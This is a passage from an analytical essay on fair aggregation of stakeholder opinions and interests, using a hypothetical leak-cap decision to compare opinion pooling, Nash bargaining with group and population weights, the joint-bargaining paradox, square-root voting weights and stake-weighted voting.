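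Dietrich and List (2014) conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear averaging has a good justification as a way to represent the members' opinions fairly, but none as a way to track the truth. Suppose every member of a climate panel gives an event a probability of 0.9, and each started with a much lower figure and raised it after seeing different private evidence. The average is 0.9, but the panel's combined evidence supports a higher probability. With three members, independent evidence and a starting probability of 0.5, multiplying the odds gives about 0.999.

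The choice of method matters for divided groups too. The alternatives that Dietrich and List discuss require credences above zero, so let Cleo's be 0.01. The ordinary mean is then 0.60. The geometric average, which they think suits people who share all their information, is 0.48 after rescaling. Their multiplicative rule, which suits people whose information is entirely private, gives 0.45. The last two results are below 0.5 mainly because Cleo is so confident that the risk theory is false.

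Elkin and Pettigrew give an argument from accuracy for using the mean. Error here is the squared distance from the truth, with a true theory counted as 1 and a false one as 0. If the risk theory is true, the mean of 0.6 has an error of 0.16, while the average error of Ada, Ben and Cleo is 0.34. If it is false, the figures are 0.36 and 0.54. Either way, the mean does better than a randomly chosen member would on average, and this holds for any group whose members differ. The argument is weak because it is so general, and would apply equally to three different numbers picked at random. It shows that averaging is safer than deferring to a random member, but it does not show whether anyone in the group knows anything about morality.

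Deriving the probability that a theory is true from people's opinions requires some link between what they believe and what is true. Suppose an official who starts at 0.5 learns that 20 of 30 people favour the risk theory. If their opinions are no more reliable than coin tosses, the official should stay at 0.5. If each person independently has a 60% chance of favouring the true theory, the official should move to 0.98. Support for the theory is 67% in both cases. The share of supporters, or the mean credence, is therefore evidence for the theory only to the extent that people's judgements are more reliable than chance. Without that link, a developer can still defend the 0.6 as a fair division of influence over a moral question, but should not publish it as the probability that the risk theory is true.

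### Interests and moral views

The averaged parliament also leaves out what happens to the people surveyed. Suppose that all ten people in the leak cap example, seven residents and three customers, have credence 0.3 in the risk theory and 0.7 in the production theory, and that the theories score a cap x at 1 − x and √x as before. The averaged parliament then sets the cap at 0.54. Multiplying the ten people's own gains, with equal exponents, gives the earlier cap of 0.18. The residents' exposure to a leak is the same in both cases, but the averaged parliament replaces it with their answers to a moral question.

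Adding egoism to the list of theories to restore interests would violate the assumption of shared scores, because egoism scores an option differently for each person. It would also make the protection of a person's interests depend on how plausible that person finds egoism. A selfish customer would get full protection, while a resident who rejected egoism would get none, even if the resident had not chosen to waive a claim for the sake of others.

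Collecting one answer that mixes interests and moral opinions is no better. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises an example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Option A benefits 40% of voters, but only 20% of the population believe it serves the common good. If the 40% vote by interest and the others vote by their moral opinions, A gets all of the first group's votes and a fifth of the second's, or 52% in total. A wins even though it benefits only a minority and most people do not believe it serves the common good.

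Mixing can also count some people's interests twice. BLTC Research's *Preference* sets out Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. Dworkin would ignore external preferences to avoid double counting. Suppose one of the three customers feels strongly for the residents and reports their utility, 1 − x, instead of √x. The seven residents now have the influence of eight people, the customer's own interest is no longer counted, and the cap falls from 0.18 to 0.11. The calculation has recorded the customer's view about how to treat residents as a benefit to the customer.

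Interests must therefore enter as the utilities in the product over persons, and moral views need a separate place. The exponents could be split equally between interests and mean credences, which gives a cap of 0.33 in this case. But nothing so far justifies an equal split, and endangering bystanders is already objectionable under the risk theory, so the residents' exposure would count in both halves.

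It seems better to use moral views to decide how the bargain should treat interests. The averaged parliament of theories could compare rules, such as equal exponents for persons and equal gains, or it could exclude some caps. Ada and Cleo would then have an equal say on how to trade safety against output, and a resident's exposure to a leak would count in full whatever the resident thought of either theory.

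## Weighting by number of people

Giving each person an equal exponent requires counting people, but a developer who consults the public often meets with organisations instead. Suppose one delegate speaks for 20 residents and another for 80 customers. The Nash rule sets the leak cap at 0.333 if the two delegates get equal weight, and at 0.667 if each of the 100 people gets equal weight. The developer could truthfully describe either procedure as giving stakeholders equal weight.

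### The joint-bargaining paradox

Counting groups instead of people can leave people worse off for negotiating together. Suppose three people can divide one unit of money if they all agree how, and get nothing otherwise. If each person's utility equals the money received, the Nash rule with equal weights gives each of them 1/3. If two of them instead negotiate as one party and split what they get equally, each party gets 1/2. The two who joined then get 1/4 each, while the third person's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

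Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox, after John Harsanyi, who discussed it in 1977. It also arises in larger groups. If c people out of n form one party and the rest stay separate, each of the party's members gets 1/(c(n − c + 1)), which is less than 1/n unless the party has one member or includes everyone. If five people out of ten form a party, each of them gets 1/30 instead of 1/10.

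Workers can still gain bargaining strength by joining a trade union, because a union can stop a factory, which one worker usually cannot do. In the three-person problem, each person can already block any deal, so joining forces adds no new threat. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues find that forming a group does not benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything without unanimous agreement, but that it can in other settings.

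*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) works through an example of the second kind by the economists Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. Two players can make 1 each alone or 2.5 together, and a third player has more to offer than either. Each of the two expects a payoff of about 1.22 if they bargain separately and 1.25 if they bargain as a unit. But if private information prevents them from making more than 2 together, bargaining as a unit lowers each one's expected payoff from 1.135 to 1.125.

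Chae and Heidhues's explanation, which Vidal-Puga adopts, is that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga formalizes this as a two-stage negotiation. First, each group picks a member at random to propose a division, which needs the other members' acceptance. Then one group's proposal is chosen at random, and it needs the other groups' acceptance. If anyone refuses, the proposer, or at the second stage the proposer's whole group, may drop out of the talks.

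If every group has the same chance in the draw, each member of the pair has a 1/4 chance of making the final proposal. Vidal-Puga instead sets a group's chance in proportion to its size. The pair's proposal then comes up two times in three, so each person has a 1/3 chance of making the final proposal and expects 1/3 of the money. In the example with private information, this change raises the pair's expected payoffs to 1.167 each, so the two now gain by bargaining as a unit.

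### Exponents as head counts

The Nash rule can account for group size through its exponents. If one resident bargains with four identical customers and all five people have an exponent of 1, the product is (1 − x) × (√x)⁴. A single customer with an exponent of 4 would give the same product and therefore the same cap. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that, for two parties, the Nash solutions with unequal weights are exactly the ones that come from copying the parties and applying the equal-weight rule. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, correspond to three copies of one party and seven of the other.

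The argument holds only if every copy gets the same utility from the outcome. A leak cap fits this condition well, because one customer's benefit from a looser cap doesn't reduce another's. The argument also requires the people in a group to have the same preferences. If 40 of the 80 customers had utility x and the other 40 had √x, multiplying everyone's utilities would give a cap of 0.75 instead of 0.667. A delegate who reported √x for all 80 would hide this difference in preferences.

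Kalai's result shows that an exponent *can* stand for a number of people, but not that it should, since a weight of 4 might equally reflect wealth or political connections.

The interpretation is also specific to the Nash rule, under which exponents of 20 and 80 treat all hundred people alike. Copying people has no effect on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because the copies' gains are the same fraction of their largest possible gains as the originals'. The cap stays at 0.382 whether there are 80 customers or 8,000. A developer could make that rule reflect group size by giving the groups weights of 20 and 80, which would move the cap to 0.779. But each customer would then get four times as large a fraction of the possible gain as each resident, merely for belonging to the bigger group.

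### Between equal groups and equal persons

Chae and Heidhues's solution gives each member of a group an exponent of one divided by the group's size. The 20 residents each get 1/20 and the 80 customers each get 1/80, so each group's exponents sum to 1 and the cap is 0.333. Each customer counts a quarter as much as each resident.

Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, prove that this rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Three of them, efficiency, scale invariance and contraction independence, come from Nash. The fourth requires that two members of the same group get the same utility if their positions are interchangeable. The fifth requires that every group get the same total when one unit is to be divided and everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree. The ordinary Nash solution, with an exponent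 of 1 for each person, satisfies all of these except the fifth. So the fifth axiom assumes that groups should be equal, and none of the axioms explains why.

Bergantiños and his co-authors also show that five solutions for more general games reduce to this rule in bargaining problems, which is why they call it a focal point. This is weak evidence that the rule is fair, because all five solutions rest on the assumption that the division into groups should affect the result. Bergantiños and his co-authors accept that the joint-bargaining paradox makes such rules inadequate in some situations, but think the paradox matters less when people cannot leave their groups, as when countries bargain over greenhouse gases.

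Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a family of rules in which a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of at least 0. The family includes equal weight for groups (α = 0) and equal weight for persons (α = 1). Chae and Moulin derive it from an axiom called Consistency and some invariance and monotonicity properties. In bargaining theory, consistency usually means that if some parties accept their payoffs and leave, applying the same rule to the remaining parties does not change what they get.

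A simpler argument also leads to powers of c. Suppose that multiplying the size of every group by the same whole number should not change the outcome. Then the ratio of two groups' weights can depend only on the ratio of their sizes. If a larger group also never gets less weight than a smaller one, the weight must be proportional to c^α for some α ≥ 0.

By the earlier formula, the Nash cap is b/(2a + b). If 20 residents have total weight a and 80 customers have total weight b, then b/a is 4^α.

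| α | Weights, residents to customers | Cap x | Yearly leak probability allowed | One customer's exponent relative to one resident's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.333 | 1 in 2,900 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1 to 2 | 0.500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.667 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 16 | 0.889 | 1 in 1,100 | 4 |

The leak probabilities use the same illustrative scale as before. The family also includes an α of 2, which may look perverse because it gives each member of the larger group more influence than each member of the smaller one. A developer who accepts Chae and Moulin's axioms must therefore still choose α.

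Models of how groups negotiate do not settle this choice. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo study two groups that divide a fixed surplus, each of which must ratify the deal by its own supermajority. A group's total share does not depend on its size, but rises with the majority it requires. This favours an α of 0 as a prediction of how groups would bargain. It is much less persuasive as a guide to fair weights, because residents would also get a tighter cap if their association changed its voting rules to require a larger majority.

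### Splitting groups and adding names

The paradox is that groups have an incentive to split up. If residents keep one seat and customers divide into more groups, each new group gets its own weight of c^α.

| α | Customers in one group | Two groups of 40 | 80 separate seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.976 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.091 |

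Customers gain by splitting when α is below 1, because the parts have more total weight than the whole, and by merging when α is above 1. Splitting and merging have no effect only when α = 1, and this property is clone independence applied to groups.

Residents can split too. If both sides divide into two equal groups, an α of 0 gives 0.333 again. But residents can fill at most 20 seats and customers can fill 80, so if everyone eventually sits alone, the cap is 0.667 whatever α the developer chose. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga model this kind of choice by letting each player stay in a group or leave and act alone. They show that players who look only one step ahead always reach a point where nobody gains by being the only one to change their choice. The pair dividing money with a third person would therefore separate, since either member who leaves gets 1/3 instead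 of 1/4.

An α of 1 removes this incentive but gives groups a reason to add names to their lists. If the customers' association doubles its list to 160 names by adding people who bought something once, the ratio of weights rises from 4 to 8 and the cap from 0.667 to 0.8. At an α of 0, the extra names would have no effect. At an α of 1/2, they would raise the cap from 0.5 to 0.586, the same increase as splitting the original list in two.

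According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), a drawback of the Nash solution, first noticed by Kalai, is that a player can often get more by fictitious means. The Nash solution is suitable for counting people because it is sensitive to their number, but this also creates an incentive to invent people.

The extra people can also be real. Vidal-Puga considers two players who can make 1 together and nothing separately, so they would get 1/2 each. A third player contributes nothing to any group but joins the second player's side. When proposal chances depend on group size, Vidal-Puga's formula gives the first player 1/3, the second 7/12 and the newcomer 1/12. He defends such results by arguing that someone who contributes nothing may still have bargaining power. That may be true in a negotiation where the newcomer can make proposals, but it is no reason for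 a developer to give weight to people whom the leak cap would not affect.

The developer can guard against padding with fairly ordinary checks. It can count people affected instead of members, using an address register for residents and purchase records for customers, and give anyone on both lists one exponent in total. If ten of the 20 residents are also among the 80 customers, there are 90 people, not 100. Splitting those ten people's exponents equally between their two interests gives a cap of 0.714. These checks are easier than checking whether two associations are really one, which any α other than 1 would require.

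### Square roots in voting

An α of 1/2 may look like a sensible compromise, and the European Union has used something close to it. Under the Treaty of Nice, the voting weights of member states in the Council were roughly proportional to population raised to the power 0.48, according to *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015). The best-known argument for square-root weights comes from voting theory and goes back to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose.

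Penrose considered yes-or-no decisions in which each constituency elects a delegate. If everyone votes independently and either answer is equally likely, the chance that one person's vote decides a constituency of n people is about √(2/(πn)), or about 18% for 20 people and 9% for 80. A voter in the larger constituency is half as likely to decide its vote, so for voters to have equal influence, the larger constituency's delegate must be decisive in the assembly twice as often, even though that delegate represents four times as many people.

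Kurz and colleagues' model fits a leak cap better, because a cap can take many values. In the model, each voter prefers some point on a line, and each delegate takes the position of their constituency's median voter. The assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions, which no alternative can beat in a majority vote. A person in a constituency of n people has a 1/n chance of being its median voter, so for everyone to have equal influence, a delegate's chance of being decisive in the assembly should be proportional to n.

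In a large assembly, a delegate's chance of being decisive is proportional to the delegate's weight times the probability density of the delegate's position at the political centre. If all voters' preferences are independent, the median of a large constituency varies less than that of a small one, so its delegate is near the centre more often, and the density grows with √n, where n is the constituency's population. A delegate from a constituency four times as large is therefore twice as likely to be at the centre, and doubling the delegate's weight as well makes the delegate decisive four times as often. Square-root weights are justified on this assumption because they make a delegate's chance of being decisive proportional to population.

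The result changes if people in the same constituency tend to agree. Kurz and colleagues model this by adding a random shift to the preferences of everyone in a constituency. The delegate's position then has a variance of about

πσ²/(2n) + τ²

where σ² is the variance of individual preferences within a constituency and τ² is the variance of the shared shifts. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not. If σ² equals τ², a constituency of 80 needs about 3.9 times the weight of a constituency of 20, which is nearly proportional. For constituencies of thousands or millions, far smaller shared shifts have the same effect. Square-root weights are therefore right only when opinion hardly follows group lines at all, whereas residents and customers disagree about the leak cap almost entirely along group lines. Even on the voting model's own terms, their case points towards an α of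 1.

There are also reasons not to apply either result to bargaining. In the assembly, a delegate's weight affects how often they get exactly what they want. With only two delegates, the one with more weight always does, so weights of 1 to 2 and 1 to 4 both put the cap at 1. Kurz and colleagues avoid such cases. If one of two constituencies has twenty times as many people as the other, they find it very debatable whether letting the larger one dictate is fairer than equal weights.

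A member's influence can differ from their share of the votes in larger bodies too. Suppose a committee has one member with three votes, who decides everything, and another with one vote. If a newcomer with two votes joins, a majority requires four votes, so the first member needs a partner and the member with one vote can complete a majority. *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) shows that existing members can gain in this way in a model of legislative bargaining, even when their votes and the decision rule stay the same. The Nash rule has no voting thresholds like the majority requirement in this example.

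Square-root weights correct for how often delegates from large constituencies hold central positions. A Nash product over persons needs no such correction, because each person's utility enters directly, whether or not it resembles their neighbours'. Some committees combine voting and bargaining by seeking consensus while knowing that a majority could impose a decision. Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, apply the Nash solution to such committees and arrive at a different voting rule from those recommended in earlier work. Square-root weights may therefore not be fair for a developer's stakeholder panel that can fall back on a vote.

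### Do numbers count because each person has a claim?

A resident might object to counting people at all. Each customer pays only their own higher prices, the resident could argue, so having eighty customers does not make any one customer's complaint worse.

But each extra customer has a separate interest that should affect the cap, just as the eighth resident did in the earlier example of ten people. This supports an α above 0, but not yet an α of 1, because the eightieth customer still has some effect when α is 1/2. The argument for 1 comes from comparing a customer with a resident. When α is 1/2, each customer's exponent is half of each resident's only because the customer belongs to a larger group, and people with an equal claim to influence can reasonably reject that reason.

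Larger groups should get more weight because each person counts equally, not because large groups deserve more as groups. Numbers are therefore irrelevant for witnesses, such as a toxicologist who is there only to give evidence. A regulator's seat is harder to weight, because other delegates already represent some of the people the regulator speaks for, and including those people in the regulator's weight would count them twice.

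The main worry about an α of 1 is that a large group can overwhelm a small one. With 8,000 customers and only 20 residents, the cap would be 0.995, leaving residents with almost no gain over manual control. An α of 1/2 would lower it only to 0.909. The result is presumably troubling because a leak could injure residents, while each customer saves a little money. Discounting group size is a poor way to deal with this difference in how strongly the cap affects people, because the discount would favour the smaller group just as much if its members were the ones with little to lose. A legal limit on the risk to any one resident would protect residents more directly, however many customers there were.

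Smaller groups may also need extra weight before they will agree to take part. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* finds that, in committees where cooperation is voluntary, groups with the least incentive to cooperate should get more weight than efficiency alone would recommend. When groups differ only in population, this supports a minimum representation for the smaller ones. The argument would apply if the 20 residents could withhold a permit that the plant needs. But the extra weight would be given to secure their consent, so it should disappear if the law changes and the plant no longer needs the permit.

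### Who is in the count

With proportional weights, who counts as affected matters as much as α. Suppose the 20 residents live on the nearest street, and a new wind survey shows that a leak could reach 60 more people. There are then 80 residents and 80 customers, and the cap falls from 0.667 to 0.333, the same change as moving α from 1 to 0.

Voting on the boundary would be circular, because someone must first decide who may vote. The boundary may also depend on which cap is chosen, since a tight cap might endanger only the nearest street and a loose one the next town. If the developer counted only people at risk under the cap it already preferred, it would leave out those with the most reason to oppose a looser one. Counting everyone whom any available cap could affect is safer. But the Nash rule is unaffected by the scale of each person's utility, so someone at the edge of the town would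 count as much as someone beside the fence. Considering stakes as well is therefore more important when the boundary is wide.

People not yet born will also live near the plant and buy its products. Counting them doesn't change the cap if both groups turn over at the same rate, because the cap depends only on the ratio of the weights. It does change the cap when the harm outlasts the benefit. For example, the plant might serve the same 80 customers for 25 years and then close, while contamination from a leak could last a century. If 20 new residents replace the old ones every 25 years, 80 residents are at risk in total, and the cap is again 0.333.

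When the number of residents is uncertain, the developer can use its expected value. If there is an even chance that a clean-up ends the danger after 25 years, the expected number is 50 and the cap is 0.444. This follows from the Nash rule, because averaging the logarithm of the product over the two possibilities gives residents an exponent of 50. However, the accuracy of the result depends on the forecast. If someone claimed that the contamination would last a thousand years, the count would rise to 800 residents and the cap would fall to 0.048. Future people cannot put their own names on a list, so a party that speaks for them can raise the count by extending the horizon. The developer should fix the horizon from evidence about the chemical before calculating the cap.

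The cap may also affect the number of future residents. A loose cap might discourage families from moving in, and a developer who counted only the remaining residents would then give future residents less weight because of the danger they faced. For people who would exist anyway but live elsewhere, the developer can avoid this problem by using the number of residents expected under continued manual control.

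The Nash rule doesn't work for people who would be born only if the plant adopted a particular cap. It measures each person's gain from the disagreement point, but these people would not exist under manual control and so have no utility there. Entering a zero would treat never existing as exactly as bad for a resident as living under the loosest legal cap. Bargaining theory offers no support for that assumption, so a developer who includes such people needs a view in population ethics about whether existence can benefit someone.

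## Weighting by stake

If an official finds it unfair that someone at the edge of town counts as much as someone beside the plant's fence, the official probably thinks that influence should depend on how much a person stands to gain or lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* defends the general principle that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it.

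### Power in proportion to stakes

A person's stake is how much the choice between the available options affects their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey understand interests in terms of human flourishing, so a stake isn't an amount of money, and strong feelings alone don't create one. A customer who would save £500 a year could have a smaller stake in the leak cap than a resident with asthma who would save nothing.

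On this principle, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are in national elections. The principle also gives some power to everyone with a stake and to no one else, which is why a town can settle local matters without consulting the rest of the world.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer two procedural arguments for weighting by stake. The first is that the usual argument from equal respect to equal power rests on an unstated assumption that people have similar stakes. When stakes differ greatly, equal votes let people with little to lose overrule people with a lot to lose, which shows little respect for the second group. The second argument is about autonomy. People control their own lives best when they alone decide matters that affect only them. If everyone had an equal vote on everything, they would all have equal but very little autonomy. By extension, people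 with more at stake in a shared decision should have more power over it.

The argument from respect also helps answer the earlier worry that unequal weights let some people overrule others without neutral grounds. A larger stake could be a neutral ground, because giving someone more weight for it doesn't imply that their judgement is better. But the parties must then agree on how to compare stakes, and residents and customers may disagree about that too.

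### Why the larger total wins

The third argument is consequentialist and relies on a theorem about votes between two options. Each person's vote is weighted by how much better one option serves their interests than the other. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the weighted votes for A add up to what its supporters would gain from A over B, and the votes for B add up to what A's opponents would lose. A therefore wins exactly when its total benefit is larger than B's.

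Brighouse and Fleurbaey respond to the objection that anyone who could measure the stakes could choose the better option without a vote. They reply that stakes measure how strongly a decision affects people's interests, but not in which direction. A council may know that moving a bus stop matters most to the people on one street without knowing whether they want it closer.

The theorem requires a separate set of weights for every pair of options. Suppose the residents' stakes in the risk-cap example are ten times larger, so their utility is 10(1 − x), while customers still have √x and the groups are the same size. In a vote between the tightest and loosest caps, residents have a stake of 10 and customers a stake of 1, so residents win. In a vote between caps of 0 and 0.0025, residents would lose only 0.025 from the looser cap and customers would gain 0.05, so customers win. The cap of 0.0025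 beats every other cap when votes are weighted this way because it gives the largest total utility. If the developer instead fixed the weights at 10 and 1 for every vote, residents would always win and the cap would be 0.

In its full form, the theorem gives priority to people who are worse off. It applies a function f to each person's interests before taking differences, and the shape of f can make the same gain count for more when the person has less. The result therefore depends heavily on f. Suppose f is the logarithm of a group's gain over disagreement. Multiplying all the residents' utilities by ten then leaves every difference unchanged, so the winning cap is the Nash cap of 0.333 whether or not the leak is ten times as harmful. The theorem is thus compatible with a cap of 0.333 or 0.0025, depending on f. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a theory of justice must supply the measure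 of stakes, so the consequentialist argument is only as strong as the theory the developer uses.

### Separate weights or a fixed budget

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, start from a different ideal, that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. They would give each person the same total amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Someone with property in Australia and the United States could vote in both countries, but only with fractions of a vote that add up to one. They object that giving more votes to people with more material interests conflicts with democratic equality.

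Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a person's weight on each decision should depend only on how much that decision affects them relative to others. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. Suppose the supporter would gain 5 and each opponent would lose 1. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one. With votes weighted in proportion to stakes, all three pass and each person gains 3 overall.

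A fixed budget would give the same result here if people divided it according to their stakes. Each would put 5/7 of a vote behind their own proposal and face only 2/7 against it. The two criteria can give different results when some people have more at stake overall, as residents would if the leak cap were more serious than anything their customers ever had to decide.

Angell and Huseby illustrate their objection to fixed budgets with Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with people in Australia and become equally affected by its border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert already has more power over the world, so equalising total power would give him less say than Brita over the Australian rules. This treats votes as valuable in themselves, when the purpose of a vote is to give people some control over their lives.

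That is a good objection to equal budgets as an ideal. But a budget doesn't require an official to collect data on how every decision affects everyone, which Angell and Huseby concede could be difficult and intrusive. They set this advantage aside because Goodin and Tanasoca present their criterion as an ideal. A developer who needs a workable procedure has reason to care about it.

Angell and Huseby also reject the priority that Brighouse and Fleurbaey give to the worse off. They argue that disadvantaged voters might use their extra votes to elect someone whose policies make them poorer, which would give them even more votes at the next election. They also object that people disagree about justice, so building one theory of it into the weights settles a question that citizens should decide together. This second objection is a serious one, because the choice of f alone can change the leak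 cap from 0.0025 to 0.333.

Angell and Huseby also object that a person whom a decision barely affects could have the larger stake merely by being worse off. This seems to misread the theorem, in which a stake is a change in someone's interests. Unless f gives the worse off extreme priority, a tiny change produces a small stake. Angell and Huseby themselves rely on a kind of priority when they answer the worry that rich people with investments everywhere would dominate. They say that interests count for more when a person has little autonomy, which requires a view about how autonomy should be distributed. They leave that view open.

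### What equal votes can cost

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, study how much welfare voting loses when it ignores stakes. Their example comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city proposed allowing taller buildings to make housing more affordable. Suppose 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, who would each gain 100 from the proposal, and 90% are homeowners who would each gain 1 from its rejection. Majority rule rejects it. For every hundred residents, rejection produces a total benefit of 90, while approval would have produced 1,000, so 91% of the possible benefit is lost. Azrieli, in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, similarly measures the general loss from equal treatment as the fraction of expected welfare given up by using the best rule that treats voters alike instead of the best rule of any kind.

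In Flanigan and colleagues' model, voters rank options but do not report their utilities. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility available to the total utility of the option the rule chooses. Without information about stakes, every rule that doesn't use chance has infinite distortion, because rankings don't show how much voters care.

Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, does much better when each vote is weighted by the voter's stake. If the stake is the voter's highest utility for any option, the distortion is at most m, the number of options. The winner gets at least 1/m of the weighted votes, and everyone who votes for it gets their highest utility. Its total utility is therefore at least 1/m of the sum of everyone's highest utilities, and no option's total can exceed that sum. No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion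 below m − 1, whatever measure of stakes it uses. For randomized rules, using stakes reduces the best possible distortion from the order of m to roughly √m.

Knowing the stakes doesn't help most of the other popular rules, because they can elect an option that nobody ranks first. If voters care only about their first choices, that option is worth nothing to anyone.

The guarantee for plurality is also weak when there are many options. With a hundred possible leak caps, plurality is guaranteed only a hundredth of the best total. The actual loss can be much smaller. With tenfold stakes for residents, stake-weighted plurality picks a cap of 0, which has a total of 10, compared with the best possible 10.025. But under that cap, customers gain nothing over manual control.

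Rough estimates of stakes are often enough. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if the estimates overstate some voters' stakes relative to others' by at most a factor of δ, the guaranteed limit on distortion grows by at most the same factor. In the housing example, an official would reach the right decision with any estimate that put a renter's stake at more than nine times a homeowner's.

### When the rule already counts stakes

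Votes need stake weights because they don't record how much people care. A developer who already has utilities on a common scale may not need the weights, depending on the aggregation rule. The table shows the leak cap for two groups of equal size, first with the original utilities, then with the residents' utilities multiplied by 10, and finally with an additional weight of 10 for residents.

| Rule | Original stakes | Residents' stakes ten times larger | Larger stakes plus a weight of 10 |
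|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.048 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.010 |
| Egalitarian | 0.382 | 0.905 | 0.382 |
| Weighted sum | 0.250 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |

The change makes no difference under the first two rules because they are scale invariant. Kıbrıs justifies this property on the grounds that infinitely many utility functions, differing only in their units and zero points, represent the same preferences over lotteries. A rule based only on those preferences therefore cannot reflect stakes, which require a comparison between people.

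The Nash solution would work against residents whose high stakes made them less willing to gamble on the cap for fear of a leak. If caution changed their utility from 1 − x to √(1 − x), the equal-weight Nash cap would rise from 0.333 to 0.5. As Kıbrıs notes, a party does better under the Nash rule when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

A sum already includes the tenfold harm, so multiplying the harm by a stake weight of 10 counts the increase twice. The original harm then has a hundred times its original influence, and the cap falls almost to the lowest level the plant can achieve. The double count is easy to miss if one analyst converts injuries and savings into a common unit and another sets the stakeholders' weights. The developer should check whether the utilities are already comparable before adding a weight for stake.

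The egalitarian rule also responds to stakes, but in the opposite direction. It loosens the cap, as it did when the residents' utilities doubled. A weight of 10 cancels the change and returns the cap to 0.382. This rule suits someone who wants to equalise benefits, but not someone who thinks people with more to lose should get more protection.

The consequentialist argument does not support the Nash cap of 0.048 either. An exponent of 10 makes one resident count like ten residents with ordinary stakes. But the total benefit is largest at a cap of 0.0025, and residents would need an exponent of about 200 for the Nash rule to choose it. Someone who wants to maximize the total should use the sum without a stake weight. The arguments from respect and autonomy give a better reason to put stakes in the exponents, since they concern people's influence on the decision. They don't establish that a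 stake ten times as large deserves exactly ten times the exponent, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that what matters is a positive relation between power and stakes.

### Who measures the stakes

Simply asking people about their stakes invites exaggeration. Posner and Weyl (2015) point out in *Voting Squared* that someone willing to pay $10 for a public project might as well claim to be willing to pay $100 if the claim costs nothing. Residents could tighten the leak cap by overstating their stakes under the sum or a Nash rule with stake weights, and by understating them under the egalitarian rule. If residents with the original stakes claimed only a tenth of them, the egalitarian cap would fall from 0.382 to 0.010.

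Scale invariance removes the benefit of multiplying one's utilities, but parties can lie in other ways. A forum post, *Lying in negotiations*, observes that a party who knows the other's true utilities can get any outcome the bargaining rule would choose for some possible set of utilities, by claiming to have that set. If customers falsely say that they would prefer manual control to any cap below 0.8, and that their gain rises steadily above that point, the equal-weight Nash cap is 0.9. Repeated dealings and evidence about what the parties really want make such lies harder.

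Charging people for influence can discourage exaggeration, but a fixed price per vote works badly. In Posner and Weyl's example, Pro would gain $1,000 from a project and each of many Cons would lose $50. If each vote costs $1 and raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, a vote is worth $10 to Pro and only 50 cents to a Con. Pro therefore buys votes and the Cons buy none, even if there are more than twenty Cons, whose combined loss would exceed Pro's gain. In several models of such markets, the person with the most intense preference alone decides the outcome.

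Posner and Weyl recommend quadratic voting, which they had founded a company to sell. Buying v votes costs v² dollars, and everyone later gets an equal share of the money collected. The price of an additional vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, so people who think their votes are equally likely to matter buy them in proportion to their stakes. With the same one-point effect per vote, Pro would buy five votes and each Con a quarter of a vote, so 21 Cons would win. The method's main weakness is that poor people will buy fewer votes for the same stake, because a dollar usually matters more to them, as Flanigan and colleagues observe.

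Flanigan and colleagues suggest that voters could instead divide a budget of influence among several elections. Each voter chooses weights whose squares add up to at most 1. Voters set their weights in proportion to their stakes if they are honest, know nothing about how others will vote, and believe their chance of deciding an election is proportional to the weight they put on it. Someone with stakes of 3 and 4 in two elections would choose weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Someone with stakes of 0.3 and 0.4 would choose the same weights, so the method reveals only the relative sizes of each voter's stakes.

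To limit this problem, an organiser can choose elections that give people similar total stakes. A question about public transport, which matters most to people without cars, could go on the same ballot as one about potholes. If voters' total stakes differ by at most a factor of δ, the distortion in each election is at most δm². But the organiser would struggle to find a question that matters as much to the plant's customers as a dangerous leak does to residents.

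Heyd and Segal (2002), in *Democratically Elected Aristocracies*, propose letting the voters judge the stakes. Voters first cast equal votes on how much weight each category of people should have, then cast weighted votes on the issue itself. Each category gets the average of the weights that voters propose for it. Suppose 20 residents say a resident should count ten times as much as a customer, and 80 customers say both should count the same. If a customer's weight is fixed at 1, a resident's average weight is 2.8, and the Nash cap falls from 0.667 to 0.417.

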